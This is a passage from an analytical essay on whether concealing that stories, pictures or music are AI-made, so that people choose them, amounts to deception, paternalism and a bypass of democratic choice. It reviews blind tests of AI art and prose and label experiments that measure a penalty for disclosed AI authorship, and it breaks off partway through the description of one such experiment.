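# Deceiving People into Choosing AI-Made Content: Consent, Paternalism and Democratic Self-Determination

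## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Many people say they do not want stories, songs, pictures or messages made by artificial intelligence, but some of them choose such material when nobody tells them where it came from. Some commentators think this choice reveals what people wanted all along, and that their stated objection was a pose or a prejudice. Critics answer that people who choose something under a false belief about it have not shown that they prefer it. They also argue that misleading people for their own benefit is wrong in itself, and that it becomes a political matter when companies or institutions do it to whole populations.

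An invented case illustrates the reasoning. Nora reads a lot of short fiction and has told the friend who runs her reading group that she does not want any written by AI. The friend thinks this is snobbery. He gives her four stories with the authors' names removed, one of them written by a language model. She likes the model's story best and asks for more by the same writer. He then tells her that a language model wrote it. He says that she has found out what she really wanted, and that he will leave the names off from now on because they only get in the way of her enjoyment.

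Nora's wish is about the provenance of content, meaning who or what made it and how. A provenance preference is separate from any preference about how the content looks, sounds or reads. Someone can have one without being able to detect the difference, just as a person may want her grandmother's ring rather than an exact copy.

### The argument in six steps

The friend's reasoning has six steps when it is extended from one reader to a public. The main objections apply to different steps, so each appears here beside the step it applies to.

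1. People say that they do not want content made by AI. Defenders of the argument sometimes doubt that they mean it, and suspect them of repeating what their circle expects to hear.
2. Someone hides the provenance, by removing a label, adding a human name or keeping quiet. Critics reply that this is deception if the aim is to have people take the work for a human being's, and that it needs their agreement beforehand.
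3. People choose the AI item, or rate it above the human one. Critics can grant the result and still deny that choosing the item amounts to consenting to it, because the chooser lacked a fact that would have made her refuse.
4. An observer calls the choice their true preference. The reply is that a choice reveals a preference only in combination with what the chooser believed, and Nora believed that she was reading a person.
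5. The observer sets the stated wish aside, for the people's own benefit. Here the charge is paternalism: the observer has put his judgement of what is good for them in place of theirs.
6. Companies or institutions do the same across a population until AI content is the normal thing to read or hear, and then cite the figures as proof that the public accepted it. Democratic critics reply that nobody ever put the question to the public.

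Few people defend all six steps in print. The sequence is a reconstruction, and someone who holds one part may reject the rest. The most widely repeated part is the inference from choice to true preference. *The AI Backlash Is Real. It's Also Not the Whole Story*, from the marketing firm Open Influence, puts it in two sentences: "People say they don't like AI content. Then they watch it." Its evidence is the growth of short serial dramas for phones, which it describes as largely AI-assisted, and the earlier success of YouTube and reality television despite their critics. This argument does not require hiding the use of AI. Viewers who know that a drama is AI-assisted and watch it anyway give better evidence about their preferences than Nora does, though they too may be watching for the plot and putting up with the rest.

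Someone can also take the first step without the second. Nora's friend could draw his conclusion about her taste, tell her, and leave the next choice to her. He would then have misled her once, but he would not have overridden any of her choices.

### What the terms mean

A revealed preference is a preference that an observer infers from what a person chooses rather than from what she says. A shopper who praises wholemeal bread but buys white every week has a revealed preference for white. Some economists treat preferences as nothing more than patterns in choice. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, sets out a standard objection, the argument from belief, with the case of Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi because she mistakes it for avocado cream. An observer who inferred that Sam likes wasabi would probably be wrong about what she will choose to eat next.

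Sam presumably regretted the mouthful, but Nora enjoyed the story, which helps her friend's defence because her enjoyment is real evidence about her taste in prose. If she had avoided AI fiction only because she expected it to be dull, she has learned that she was wrong about at least one story. If she wanted to read something written by a person, the test had no bearing on that wish, because her friend had withheld the one fact she needed to act on it. Much of the dispute depends on which of these two reasons people have, and a statement such as "I don't like AI writing" could express either.

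Deception is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, and it does not require a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of a person who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief. Non-disclosure is not telling someone a fact. A café that does not mention which dairy supplies its milk ordinarily deceives nobody. The two overlap, because a person can deceive by staying silent. Some philosophers therefore extend the definition of deception to cover causing someone to persist in a false belief that she would otherwise have given up. This extension matters for AI content because, where readers already assume that a human wrote what they are reading, a publisher can maintain that belief by staying silent. An attempt to deceive counts as deception only if it succeeds. A reader who guessed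 the truth, or who never formed a view about the author, was not deceived about it, even if the publisher hoped she would be.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or misdirecting a person's reasoning, as when someone makes a friend doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his. Philosophers disagree about the exact test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports a two-part test from the political theorist Robert Goodin: whether the interference is deceptive, and whether it goes against the presumed will of the person subject to it. Nora had announced her will in advance, so it does not have to be presumed.

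Paternalism is overriding or replacing a person's judgement about her own affairs, for her good. A doctor acts paternalistically, for example, when he prescribes a dummy pill as though it were medicine because the patient will feel better for taking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it lacks her consent, and the person acting does so only because he believes it will benefit her. Lying to her counts as a clear case of interference, and so does withholding information she has a right to.

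The condition about motive considerably narrows the charge of paternalism. A publisher that drops the label to save on authors' fees may be deceiving its readers, but it is not treating them paternalistically. Nora's friend is treating her paternalistically, though he might defend himself by saying that he only corrected a mistake. The encyclopedia does distinguish interference with mistakes about facts from interference with mistakes about values, which is harder to justify. His defence works if Nora's objection was a prediction about quality, but not if she wanted a human author for its own sake, since then she had made no factual mistake for him to correct.

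Valid consent is agreement that changes what others may do to a person, and some false beliefs defeat it. Suppose a vegetarian accepts a beef dumpling because the cook tells her it is mushroom. She has not consented to eat beef, and enjoying the dumpling does not change that. The beef is a deal-breaker, a fact that would have led her to refuse had she known it. Many other false beliefs do not defeat consent. For example, she can be wrong about who folded the dumpling and still consent to eat it.

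Democratic self-determination is the ability of a group's members to decide together, as equals, the terms they live under. Suppose a town has to decide whether to let cars into its market square. The residents can debate it and vote. If the council instead opens the square one night without notice, counts the cars a month later and announces that the town has chosen, it has measured how much people drive through the square when it is open, without letting the residents decide together whether it should be. Some of those who drove through might have voted to keep the square closed, provided everyone else stayed out too.

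### Whether the stated wish is sincere, and whether it should count

The quickest way to dismiss a provenance preference is to deny that people really hold it. Danco (2026), in *This Essay is 10% AI Generated*, published in August by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sees "all the hallmarks of classic preference falsification" in how people receive AI writing. The social scientist Timur Kuran coined that term in a 1995 book, and The Hindu quotes his definition as "the act of misrepresenting one's genuine wants under perceived social pressures." For example, an employee might praise the boss's plan in a meeting and curse it at home. Danco thinks it presumptuous to suppose that AI could become great at code and stay inferior in prose for much longer, and expects the market to move towards what readers truly prefer, but says only "we'll see" about what that preference is.

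In a passage that Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes, Kuran's private preference is the one a person would express if there were no social pressure. A blind test, in which people choose without knowing who made each item, cannot show whether they are falsifying their preferences. It removes the social pressure, but it also hides the information a sincere objector would need, so one who cannot spot AI prose would give the same answers as a hypocrite who secretly enjoys it. Telling them apart would require letting people choose in private with the labels on, because someone who condemns AI novels in company but buys labelled ones at home is falsifying a preference.

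The rest of Danco's essay is in tension with its opening claim. He admits that he does not like editing or publishing AI-written work, and says that much of the time "you can feel it". People who do the shaming usually run a text through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of it AI wrote, and post the score. The people he sees doing this mostly work in technology and generally support AI. If he is right about them, pressure to disapprove of AI is a poor explanation of their behaviour. He draws his own explanation from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that readers use authorship to sort texts, relate them to one another and police them. Danco concludes that people want authorship "because it is meaning".

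That is very close to saying that readers have a provenance preference and a reason for it. He also does not propose to hide anything. At the end of the essay, he says that he typed every word and worked through some of the ideas with an AI model, which explains the ten per cent in the title. His forecast about the market could still come true, since readers may come to accept labelled AI prose as it improves, but that would not show that their earlier dislike was insincere.

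A blunter objection grants that people are sincere but holds that a difference readers cannot detect cannot matter to them. Salomé Viljoen, a law professor at the University of Michigan, answers this in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. Buyers want to know whether food contains genetically modified ingredients, whether children worked in the supply chain, and whether a product is American-made. Commercial law generally centres on consumer choice and does not make buyers justify such wishes, and Viljoen sees no reason to treat human authorship differently.

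The comparison shows that a difference can matter to people even if they cannot detect it. Shoppers in a blind tasting could not pick out the chocolate made with child labour, but this would not show that they approve of child labour. It is less clear how closely the comparison fits AI writing. Child labour injures someone other than the buyer, worries about genetically modified food are often about health, and a preference for domestic goods may come from loyalty. An objection to AI writing could resemble any of these, or none. A sincere wish to know something also does not always oblige others to reveal it. A reader might want to know a novelist's religion, but few people would think the publisher is obliged to tell her. Viljoen limits the claim to demands that are "salient and material", but people can still disagree about which demands qualify.

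The same essay gives a reason to doubt that markets will resolve the matter. Customers want human work, but it costs more to produce than AI imitations and they are unlikely to notice the substitution, so a firm gains by passing off AI work as human. Viljoen's leading example is McClatchy, the American newspaper chain that owns the *Miami Herald*. In April 2026 it introduced a tool that reshapes reporters' work into new articles, and it wanted to run them under the reporters' names. One executive said that human bylines would show "authority" to Google and so raise the articles in search results. Journalists at several of the papers withheld their bylines in protest. The executive was talking about search rankings and not directly about readers, so the episode is imperfect evidence of what readers want. It does show that the company saw value in human authorship and meant to claim it for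 articles a machine had assembled. Danco's market can follow readers' preferences about authorship only if readers know which articles a machine assembled.

### Questions to ask of each case

Hidden or disputed AI authorship has come up in laboratory comparisons, on an emotional support service, on music platforms, in an online forum, in a study of group deliberation, among Wikipedia's volunteers, and in legislatures deciding on labels. Which steps of the argument hold depends on the setting, and five questions help identify the relevant differences.

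- What did people believe about who or what had made the content? Where they held no belief, or a true one, the charge of deception fails.
- Had they agreed to be kept in the dark? Volunteers in a drug trial accept that some of them will get a dummy pill, without learning which. This is authorised deception, and it wrongs people much less than the unannounced kind, if it wrongs them at all.
- Did the hidden fact matter to them, and was it a deal-breaker or a detail?
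- Who drew a conclusion from their choice, and what was it? "Readers liked this prose" is a modest claim. "Readers do not mind AI authorship" goes a good deal further, and the same data may support only the modest one.
- Could they still decide otherwise, singly or together, once they knew? Nora can leave her reading group. A listener whose every playlist mixes in unlabelled songs may have nowhere to go, and a public that learns of a change only after it is complete may find it costly to reverse.

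## Blind tests of AI pictures and prose

Commentators who think people like AI work more than they admit often cite blind tests, and they still cite one from late 2024. The blogger Scott Alexander posted fifty pictures on his site, Astral Codex Ten, and asked readers which ones humans had made. Twenty-four were by painters and digital artists, from the fifteenth century to the present, and twenty-six came from AI image generators. He called the test the AI Art Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a person's. More than 11,000 people took part. In *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, Alexander reported a median score of 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

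He chose the pictures to make the task hard. He excluded AI images with garbled text or misshapen hands, and mostly avoided the familiar look of DALL-E, a popular generator. He also avoided human pictures of subjects that generators of the time could not manage, such as tangled wrestlers. He conceded that this made the test unlike everyday life, where many AI images have such flaws. The newsletter writer Max Read thought the selection biased the test, because it compared the AI images that most resemble human art with the human art that most resembles AI images. He also objected that people were comparing files on a screen. The original of one human entry, Ingres's *Apotheosis of Homer*, is a canvas of roughly twelve feet by sixteen.

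### From favourites to a headline

After judging the pictures, respondents named their favourite. The two most popular were both AI-made, as were six of the top ten. First place went to an impressionist-looking café by a river. Alexander then looked separately at the 1,278 people who had given AI art the lowest of five ratings. Their two most popular pictures were also AI-made, as were five of their top ten.

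He headed this finding "Even Many People Who Thought They Hated AI Art Preferred It", and the news site Futurism ran a similar headline on Landymore's article, *Even People Who Hate AI Art Appear to Actually Prefer AI Art*. Others drew stronger conclusions. The AI researcher David Dalrymple, whom Read quotes, wrote on Twitter that "people who categorically dislike AI art are literally wrong". In 2026 the essayist Richard Hanania, in *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, cited the test as a sign that if you think AI work is bad, "there's a decent chance it's all in your head."

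The headline result depends on counting pictures rather than people. Among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, votes for AI pictures were concentrated on a few, which topped the list even though only 47% of the group had an AI-made favourite. Because 52% of the pictures in the test were AI-made, this group chose AI pictures slightly less often than if they had picked at random. Respondents as a whole leaned slightly towards AI, with 55.6% of favourites AI-made.

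Alexander's opinion question also covered only the artistic merit of AI art, which is narrower than hatred of it, and left aside social questions such as whether it plagiarises human artists. Someone who liked the pictures but rejected them on principle should have given a high score. The lowest group therefore consisted of people who thought AI art was bad art, and the test gave them good reason to reconsider. In their defence, Alexander said they might be tired of seeing so many poor AI images, which his hand-picked set left out.

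In his survey, Alexander asked people what they thought of the pictures' quality, not whether they preferred art made by humans. Hanania misstates this when he writes that people preferred AI art even if they had said they strongly preferred works made by humans.

### What people believed about their favourites

Alexander published the responses with identifying details removed. Respondents had judged whether a human or an AI made each picture, so the data also show what they believed about their favourite, which the headline left out. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines this for the 9,152 respondents who had named a favourite and judged who made it.

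They had to deal with two nuisances. Some people call almost everything human, and some pictures look human to almost everyone. Their model removes both:

JudgedHuman(i, j) = β × Favourite(i, j) + α(i) + γ(j) + error

The left-hand side is 1 if respondent i called picture j human and 0 if not. Favourite is 1 for the one picture that the respondent named as their favourite and 0 for the other forty-nine. The fixed effects α(i) and γ(j) account for how readily that person says "human" in general and how human the picture looks to people in general. The coefficient β is then the extra probability that someone calls a picture human when it is their favourite.

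Chen and colleagues estimate that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite (β, 95% confidence interval 21.3 to 22.9). In the raw figures, people called their favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The gap was in the same direction for all fifty pictures. Even with *Ancient Gate*, an AI image that few people mistook for human work, 22% of those who liked it best thought it was human-made, compared with 9% of the rest.

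Recognition of famous paintings explains little of the link, which was still 22.6 points among people who had seen none of the pictures before. A tendency for people who like old paintings to call every old-looking picture human also explains little of it, since the link fell only to between 19 and 20 points when the comparison was restricted to pictures that the same people tend to call human. The link was about the same size whether the favourite was human-made (22.4) or AI-made (21.8).

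The results broken down by people's opinion of AI art are the most relevant to the headline. In the table below, the first three columns of figures come from Chen and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from their percentages.

| Opinion of AI art | Respondents | Favourite was AI-made | Took that AI favourite for human work | Chose an AI picture and judged it AI | Chose any picture they judged AI |
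|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1,106 | 47% | 80% | 9% | 12% |
| 2 | 1,891 | 53% | 78% | 12% | 16% |
| 3 | 2,181 | 55% | 69% | 17% | 22% |
| 4 | 2,620 | 60% | 64% | 22% | 28% |
| 5 (highest) | 1,270 | 60% | 56% | 26% | 36% |

Of the 1,106 people in the most hostile group, about 520 (47%) chose an AI-made picture. About 416 of them believed that a person had made it, which leaves roughly 104 people, or 9% of the group, who chose an AI-made picture and thought AI had made it. Among the most favourable respondents, 60% chose an AI-made picture and 44% of those identified it correctly, or about 26% of the group. The most favourable respondents were therefore nearly three times as likely as the most hostile to choose an AI-made picture that they believed was AI-made. Comparing only which pictures people chose gives a gap of 13 points and makes the hostile group look inconsistent.

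The last column also counts people whose favourite was a human picture that they mistook for AI work, so it may better reflect what people thought they were choosing. Respondents called about 48% of all the pictures AI, and the hostile and favourable groups answered "human" about equally often overall. Yet only 12% of the hostile group and 36% of the favourable group thought their favourite was AI work.

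The objectors also had the highest accuracy of the five groups, at 63.9%. When they picked an AI image, it tended to be one that had fooled other people as well. Of the other respondents, 54% took the objectors' AI favourites for human work, compared with 38% for the enthusiasts' AI favourites. Chen and colleagues found that even when people from the two groups had chosen the same picture, the objectors were about 9 percentage points more likely to believe that a person had made it.

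None of this proves that objectors chose their favourites because they believed humans had made them. People named their favourite after they had finished judging, so they may have chosen from the pictures they had already called human. But someone who was moved by a picture, and assumed that machines could not move her, could equally have concluded that a person made it. This second explanation favours Alexander's argument, because it means the objectors were mistaken about what machines can do, and the answer key corrects that mistake. Chen and colleagues found some support for each explanation, but their data cannot separate the two. The link was strongest among the most hostile respondents, at 24.8 points, as one would expect if a wish for human work was driving it, but it was still 16.6 points among the people who rated AI art most highly. "Judged it AI" also includes many uncertain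 guesses, so even the 9% were not all confident that their favourite was AI art. Under either explanation, very few of the people who disliked AI art chose a picture that they believed to be AI art.

### Two tests of short prose

The New York Times ran a similar exercise with writing in March 2026. Its quiz, by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson, showed readers five pairs of short passages and asked which passage in each pair they preferred. One was by a well-known author and the other by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. According to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, an essay on a discussion forum, the Times had given Claude the human passage and asked it to write a version in its own voice. In an early count, 86,000 readers had taken part and 54% favoured the AI.

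The forum essay lists the split for each pair, and most were close to even. Claude got 50% against Cormac McCarthy, 49% against Ursula Le Guin, 48% against the poet Elizabeth Bishop and 44% against Hilary Mantel. The exception was science writing, where 65% preferred Claude to Carl Sagan. Claude's average was 51% across the five pairs, but just under 48% without the Sagan pair. A lead that depends on one passage out of five is weak evidence about AI prose in general, though it is remarkable that a model came close to matching these writers at all.

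The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objected that Claude had also picked the human passages, and that not all of them were especially good. FlowingData, a site about data graphics, noted that isolated short passages do not need sustained coherence and expected longer ones to favour human writers for now. According to a reader's comment on *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, the newspaper told people who had mostly picked the AI passages that this did not mean AI was "better" at writing than humans, but did suggest that the gap was closing.

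The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence had set up a more even contest the previous August. In *So ... is AI writing any good?* (Lawrence, 2025), he posted eight stories of about 350 words, each about a demon. ChatGPT 5 wrote four of them with minimal prompting, Lawrence wrote one, and the established fantasy authors Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron wrote the other three. He told readers that some of the stories were AI-written, and under each one he asked whether it was AI and how good it was.

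In *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, Lawrence (2025) reported that most readers correctly guessed whether a human or an AI had written three of the stories and guessed wrong on three others, while the votes on two more were too close to call. The AI stories had the higher average rating, and one of them was rated highest of all. One of the contributing authors got four out of five guesses wrong and ranked two AI stories first. In Lawrence's earlier test (2023), AI pieces came second and third, but the human authors did better overall.

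Votes fell from about 3,000 on the first question to 1,129 on the last, so the later ratings come only from readers who kept going. Lawrence did not present the test as rigorous science. He chose the length at which AI does best and his fellow novelists had least practice, because he wanted to find the point where readers could no longer tell AI writing from human writing. He thought humans would win every time with novellas. *AIs can beat human fiction writers*, a blog post, argues that only one of the eight stories, a human one, was competently written and that most of the others were atrocious. If that is right, the AI got higher ratings than the humans in a field of mostly poor stories.

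### Whether preference or guessing comes first

Max Read's main objection to such quizzes, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, is that people who know a machine wrote one of two passages will look for it, even if the instructions ask only which passage is better. He suggests that they first decide from the style which passage a person wrote and then prefer that one. They expect human writing to be smooth and clear, and machine writing to be odd or confused. Language models now write smoothly, and good authors are often difficult, so readers pick the wrong passage. Read bases this partly on an experiment in which readers took AI poems for human ones more often than the reverse.

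If he is right, some people voted for AI prose because they were trying to vote for human prose. Inferring their true preference from their choice would then give the opposite of what they wanted. The theory also predicts that readers will start to prefer clumsier writing as they learn to associate polish with machines. Read thinks the suspicion that now falls on any text with em dashes is an early sign of this.

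The art test only partly supports him, because its data are consistent with people judging either authorship or quality first. Lawrence asked readers about authorship before quality, so their ratings are open to the same doubt. In all these tests, it is unclear how many votes were based on the writing or picture alone.

### Why a choice reveals a preference only given a belief

A blind choice can mislead even if Read is wrong and people judge quality separately from authorship. Suppose a reader's satisfaction with a story is the sum of a score for how well it reads and a bonus of 3 if a person wrote it. If an AI story scores 8 for how well it reads and a human story scores 6, the reader would choose the AI story in a blind test, although the human story would give more total satisfaction (9 against 8).

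| What the reader believes | AI story | Human story | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth about both | 8 + 0 = 8 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Human |
| That people wrote both | 8 + 3 = 11 | 6 + 3 = 9 | AI |
| That each is as likely human as not | 8 + 1.5 = 9.5 | 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 | AI |

Her preferences are the same in every row, and only her beliefs change. An observer who sees her choose blind and concludes that she prefers to read AI fiction will predict the wrong choice once she can see the names.

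More generally, suppose she gives the AI story a probability p of having a human author, and the other story a probability q. She picks the AI story whenever 8 + 3p is greater than 6 + 3q, or equivalently, whenever q − p is less than two thirds. Her wish for a human author can therefore change her choice only if she is very good at telling the stories apart. In Alexander's test, respondents called 63% of the human pictures human and 42% of the AI ones, a gap of 21 points. These are shares of answers, not one person's confidence, but they suggest that most people are far from the 67-point gap she would need.

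If she cannot tell the stories apart at all, p equals q and the bonus cancels out. She then chooses the AI story whether human authorship is worth 0, 3 or 30 to her, so her choice cannot show whether she cares about it. Beck's Sam discovered the wasabi on the first mouthful, but this reader could keep choosing AI stories for years without noticing that AI wrote them.

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), Amartya Sen objected that economists who infer preferences from choices alone ignore what people can tell them about their reasons. The philosopher Daniel Hausman's central objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a method from a similar idea in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They still use people's choices to judge what is good for them, but they allow an analyst to exclude choices made under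 suspect conditions, such as when the chooser misunderstood her options. By that rule, the second row of the table is poor evidence about what would be good for this reader.

Bernheim and Rangel's method does not settle the argument about AI work, because someone still has to say which choices are suspect. They distinguish the options themselves from what they call ancillary conditions, features of the situation that can sway a choice but should not count in judging it, such as the order of dishes on a menu. A critic of concealment treats authorship as part of the option, so a reader who confuses a person's story with a machine's has misunderstood what she is choosing. A defender of concealment can treat the label as an ancillary condition that sets off a prejudice, and so disregard the choice made with the label when judging what the reader prefers. Hanania's "all in your head" is close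 to that view. The choices alone cannot show which description is right. That depends on whether the reader would, on reflection, count authorship among the things she wants, and the simplest way to find out is to ask her.

The defender has another reply that is harder to dismiss. In the second row the reader expects 11 points. If her bonus is only a pleasant feeling that comes from believing in a human author, she gets all 11 as long as nobody tells her the truth, and concealment leaves her better off than an honest label would. If the bonus depends on a person having really written the story, she gets 8, which is less than the 9 she could have had. So the case for concealment works only if people care about the feeling and not about who actually wrote the story. Some probably do, but Mark Lawrence does not seem to be one of them. He ran the test and accepted that the AI won, but said he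 would never read AI fiction for pleasure because he sees no reason to read what nobody could be bothered to write. A commenter under Lawrence's results thought one of the human stories was the worst of the eight, but still found poor human writing more interesting than serviceable AI prose. For both of them the bonus is evidently larger than the gap in quality.

### What the tests do establish

By the same calculation, when people cannot tell who made two items, the bonus cancels and only their view of the quality is left. Blind tests therefore rank items by how good they seem to the people taking the test, and the results have seriously weakened the belief that AI work is visibly bad. Lawrence's readers gave machine prose the higher marks, which needs explaining if any sensitive reader can feel its emptiness.

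Better-controlled research supports the same conclusion. The University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns author's voice, even experts prefer it* reports that readers with graduate training in writing usually preferred human prose to that of a model given instructions and a few examples. Lay readers often rated this AI prose higher. When the researchers trained the model further on a particular author's books, the experts' preferences also shifted sharply towards the AI. Hanania's own experiment tested recognition rather than quality, but it is also evidence against the idea that the difference is obvious. He asked readers to pick out his real article from three versions. In one round 67% chose correctly, while in the other only 47% did and 38% chose Claude's version.

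"Quality" in these tests means what pleases people on brief exposure. Read does not dispute that people preferred the AI pictures, but he attributes this to a taste for kitsch and calls the winning café scene art for a dentist's office. One of his commenters recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge students unsigned poems and found that they tended to prefer the mediocre ones and dismiss the difficult ones as incoherent. The commenter concludes that an author's name gives readers context, and that removing it makes their judgement worse. That may be true of difficult poems, but the argument is weaker for a 350-word story about a demon, which readers should be able to judge without knowing who wrote it.

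Another of Read's commenters argues against the popular inference by comparing AI prose to antifreeze, which tastes sweet. People might well prefer antifreeze to a plain cracker and water in a blind tasting, but only if nobody told them what it was. The comparison is unfair to AI prose in one way, since antifreeze poisons people whatever they think about it, and whether unlabelled AI writing harms its readers is part of the dispute. The logic is still right, because the tasting would be a sound test of sweetness but wouldn't show that people want more antifreeze.

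The people who ran these tests did not wrong the people who took them. Alexander's respondents knew they would see both kinds of picture, and the Times's and Lawrence's readers knew that a machine had written some of the text. They agreed to wait for the answers and later received them. Leaving off the labels was therefore authorised deception at most. It was probably not deception at all, because people who know that a picture may be AI-made have only guessed wrongly if they take it for human work. Nora's friend, by contrast, gave her the four stories without any such warning.

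The mistakes were in how commentators interpreted the results. "Readers gave the AI stories higher marks" is a fair report of Lawrence's test, and PC Gamer's headline, *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, stays close to it. "People who hate AI art prefer it" leaves out what those people believed they were choosing. Hanania still thinks authorship matters. Towards the end of his essay, he describes a provenance preference, predicting that there will be no demand for commentary produced without any humans because reading an author is partly a social experience.

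## Experiments that change only the label

People who would leave AI labels off have a better argument than the headlines about blind tests. They can argue that the preference for human work is a prejudice, and that hiding the label lets people judge the work itself. The usual model is the orchestra audition, where many American orchestras began putting a screen between candidates and jury in the 1970s. The economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse estimated in *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000) that the screen helped women get past the preliminary rounds. Their figures are noisy and statisticians still argue over them, but hardly anyone thinks that a screen wrongs a jury. On this view, what Nora's friend did was no different from putting up a screen.

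The comparison works only if labels change how people judge the same work. Researchers test this with label experiments, in which they keep the content fixed and change only what they tell people about who made it. The disclosure penalty is the drop in ratings when people think AI made the work.

### Paintings and poems

Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, ran an early experiment of this kind with thirty AI-generated pictures from the art-generating website Artbreeder. They randomly labeled each picture "human-created" or "AI-created" for each participant, so the same picture could have different labels for different people. The 149 participants in the first study rated the pictures from 1 to 5 on four questions.

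The pictures with the human label scored higher on all four ratings. The gap was 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread) for how much people liked a picture, 0.22 for its beauty, 0.47 for how profound it was and 0.61 for how much money it was worth. A second study with 148 people found the same four gaps. Its participants also thought the human-labelled pictures had taken more effort and time. They had signed up to evaluate art without knowing that some labels would be false, and the researchers told them afterwards.

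Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, whose 2024 experiments inform Max Read's theory of quizzes, asked 696 people to rate ten poems on fourteen qualities. Five were by poets from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the other five in the style of other poets. One group read that a named poet had written each poem, and another read that an AI program had. The third group read nothing about authorship and, after rating each poem, guessed who or what had written it.

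Chen and colleagues reanalysed these data alongside the art test. Readers who saw a poet's name rated the quality of the poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale than readers who saw the AI label. Readers who saw no label preferred the AI poems, rating them 5.30 compared with 4.18 for the human ones. Yet they rated poems they believed were human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed were AI-made, after adjusting for differences between the poems.

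Other researchers have found the same combination. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* (Grassini and Koivisto, 2024) reports that people liked images actually made by AI more than human ones, despite a bias against AI. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers liked AI poems more on average (2.0 against 1.4) but gave lower ratings to poems they believed were AI-made.

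This helps the case for hidden labels, since people seem to enjoy the work until they suspect its source. But the English poems are a weak test because the human label named the poet, so part of the 0.81 points may be respect for Shakespeare. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, adds that about 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and that most of the chosen poets did not write for mass appeal. He thinks Longfellow or Dorothy Parker might have done better. He also shows that a rule about stanza and rhyme, which treats tidy four-line stanzas as a sign of ChatGPT, correctly sorts about 88% of the poems in Porter and Machery's collection. The readers had a wrong idea of what AI verse was like, and Davis expects that a few examples would have corrected it. He is certain that the real Whitman is far better than the imitation, but accepts that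 liking the cheery, shallow one "may be perfectly reasonable".

### Attempts to make the penalty shrink

If the penalty is a prejudice, reassurance or better information might reduce it. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans tested many ways of changing it, in sixteen experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. They registered their plans for each experiment in advance. Participants typically read one poem or story and were told, at random, that either an AI or a person had written it. The penalty averaged 6.2% across the sixteen experiments, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school. But in one early experiment, the AI label lowered enjoyment and had no clear effect on ratings of quality or creativity.

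| What the researchers varied | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|
| First-person or third-person writing | No consistent change |
| Poetry or prose, and the emotional tone | No reliable change |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the repeat |
| Asking readers to judge artistry, or quality and coherence | No change |
| An article beforehand about what AI can do | No change |
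| Presenting the AI in human terms, with a name and gender | Larger in one experiment, no change in four others |
| Saying that a person had written the piece with AI help | About the same penalty as for AI alone |
| Using prize-winning stories instead of ChatGPT's | The penalty remained |

The last row describes an experiment that used winning stories from a competition, so that readers wouldn't be reacting to weak prose. Readers marked these stories down by nearly the same amount whether they thought an AI had written them (0.393 points) or a person had written them using AI (0.390). As Raj said in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, experiments that hold the writing constant don't measure how good AI writing is.

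Perceived authenticity did account for the penalty wherever the researchers measured it. People found the same text less authentic under the AI label, and once the analysis controlled for authenticity, the label made no further significant difference. This finding may come close to restating the penalty rather than explaining it. If "authentic" partly means that a person meant what the text expresses, readers who think an AI wrote it should rate its authenticity low.

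People who disclose their use of AI are also penalised. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarises thirteen experiments that Martin Reimann and Oliver Schilke of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 people. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more gently, for example by saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had checked the result. It fell most when someone else exposed the use of AI.

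*Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026) describes an experiment in which people heard the same short composition, credited either to the famous film composer Hans Zimmer or to a first-year music student. When the description mentioned AI, Zimmer's reputation suffered as well as the student's, although listeners assumed that Zimmer had relied on AI less.

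These results explain why people hide their use of AI, but they do not show that audiences are irrational. A student may reasonably trust a professor less for having AI read her essays, because she wanted the professor's attention as well as an accurate grade. Her trust differs from a rating of a story because the story is the same under either label, whereas what the professor did is not.

### Lower ratings at the same price

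The best evidence against taking the penalty at face value comes from an experiment that used money to test participants' opinions. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the American author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. All 654 participants read a short biography of Brown. Half then learned that ChatGPT had written the story, and the other half continued to believe that Brown had.

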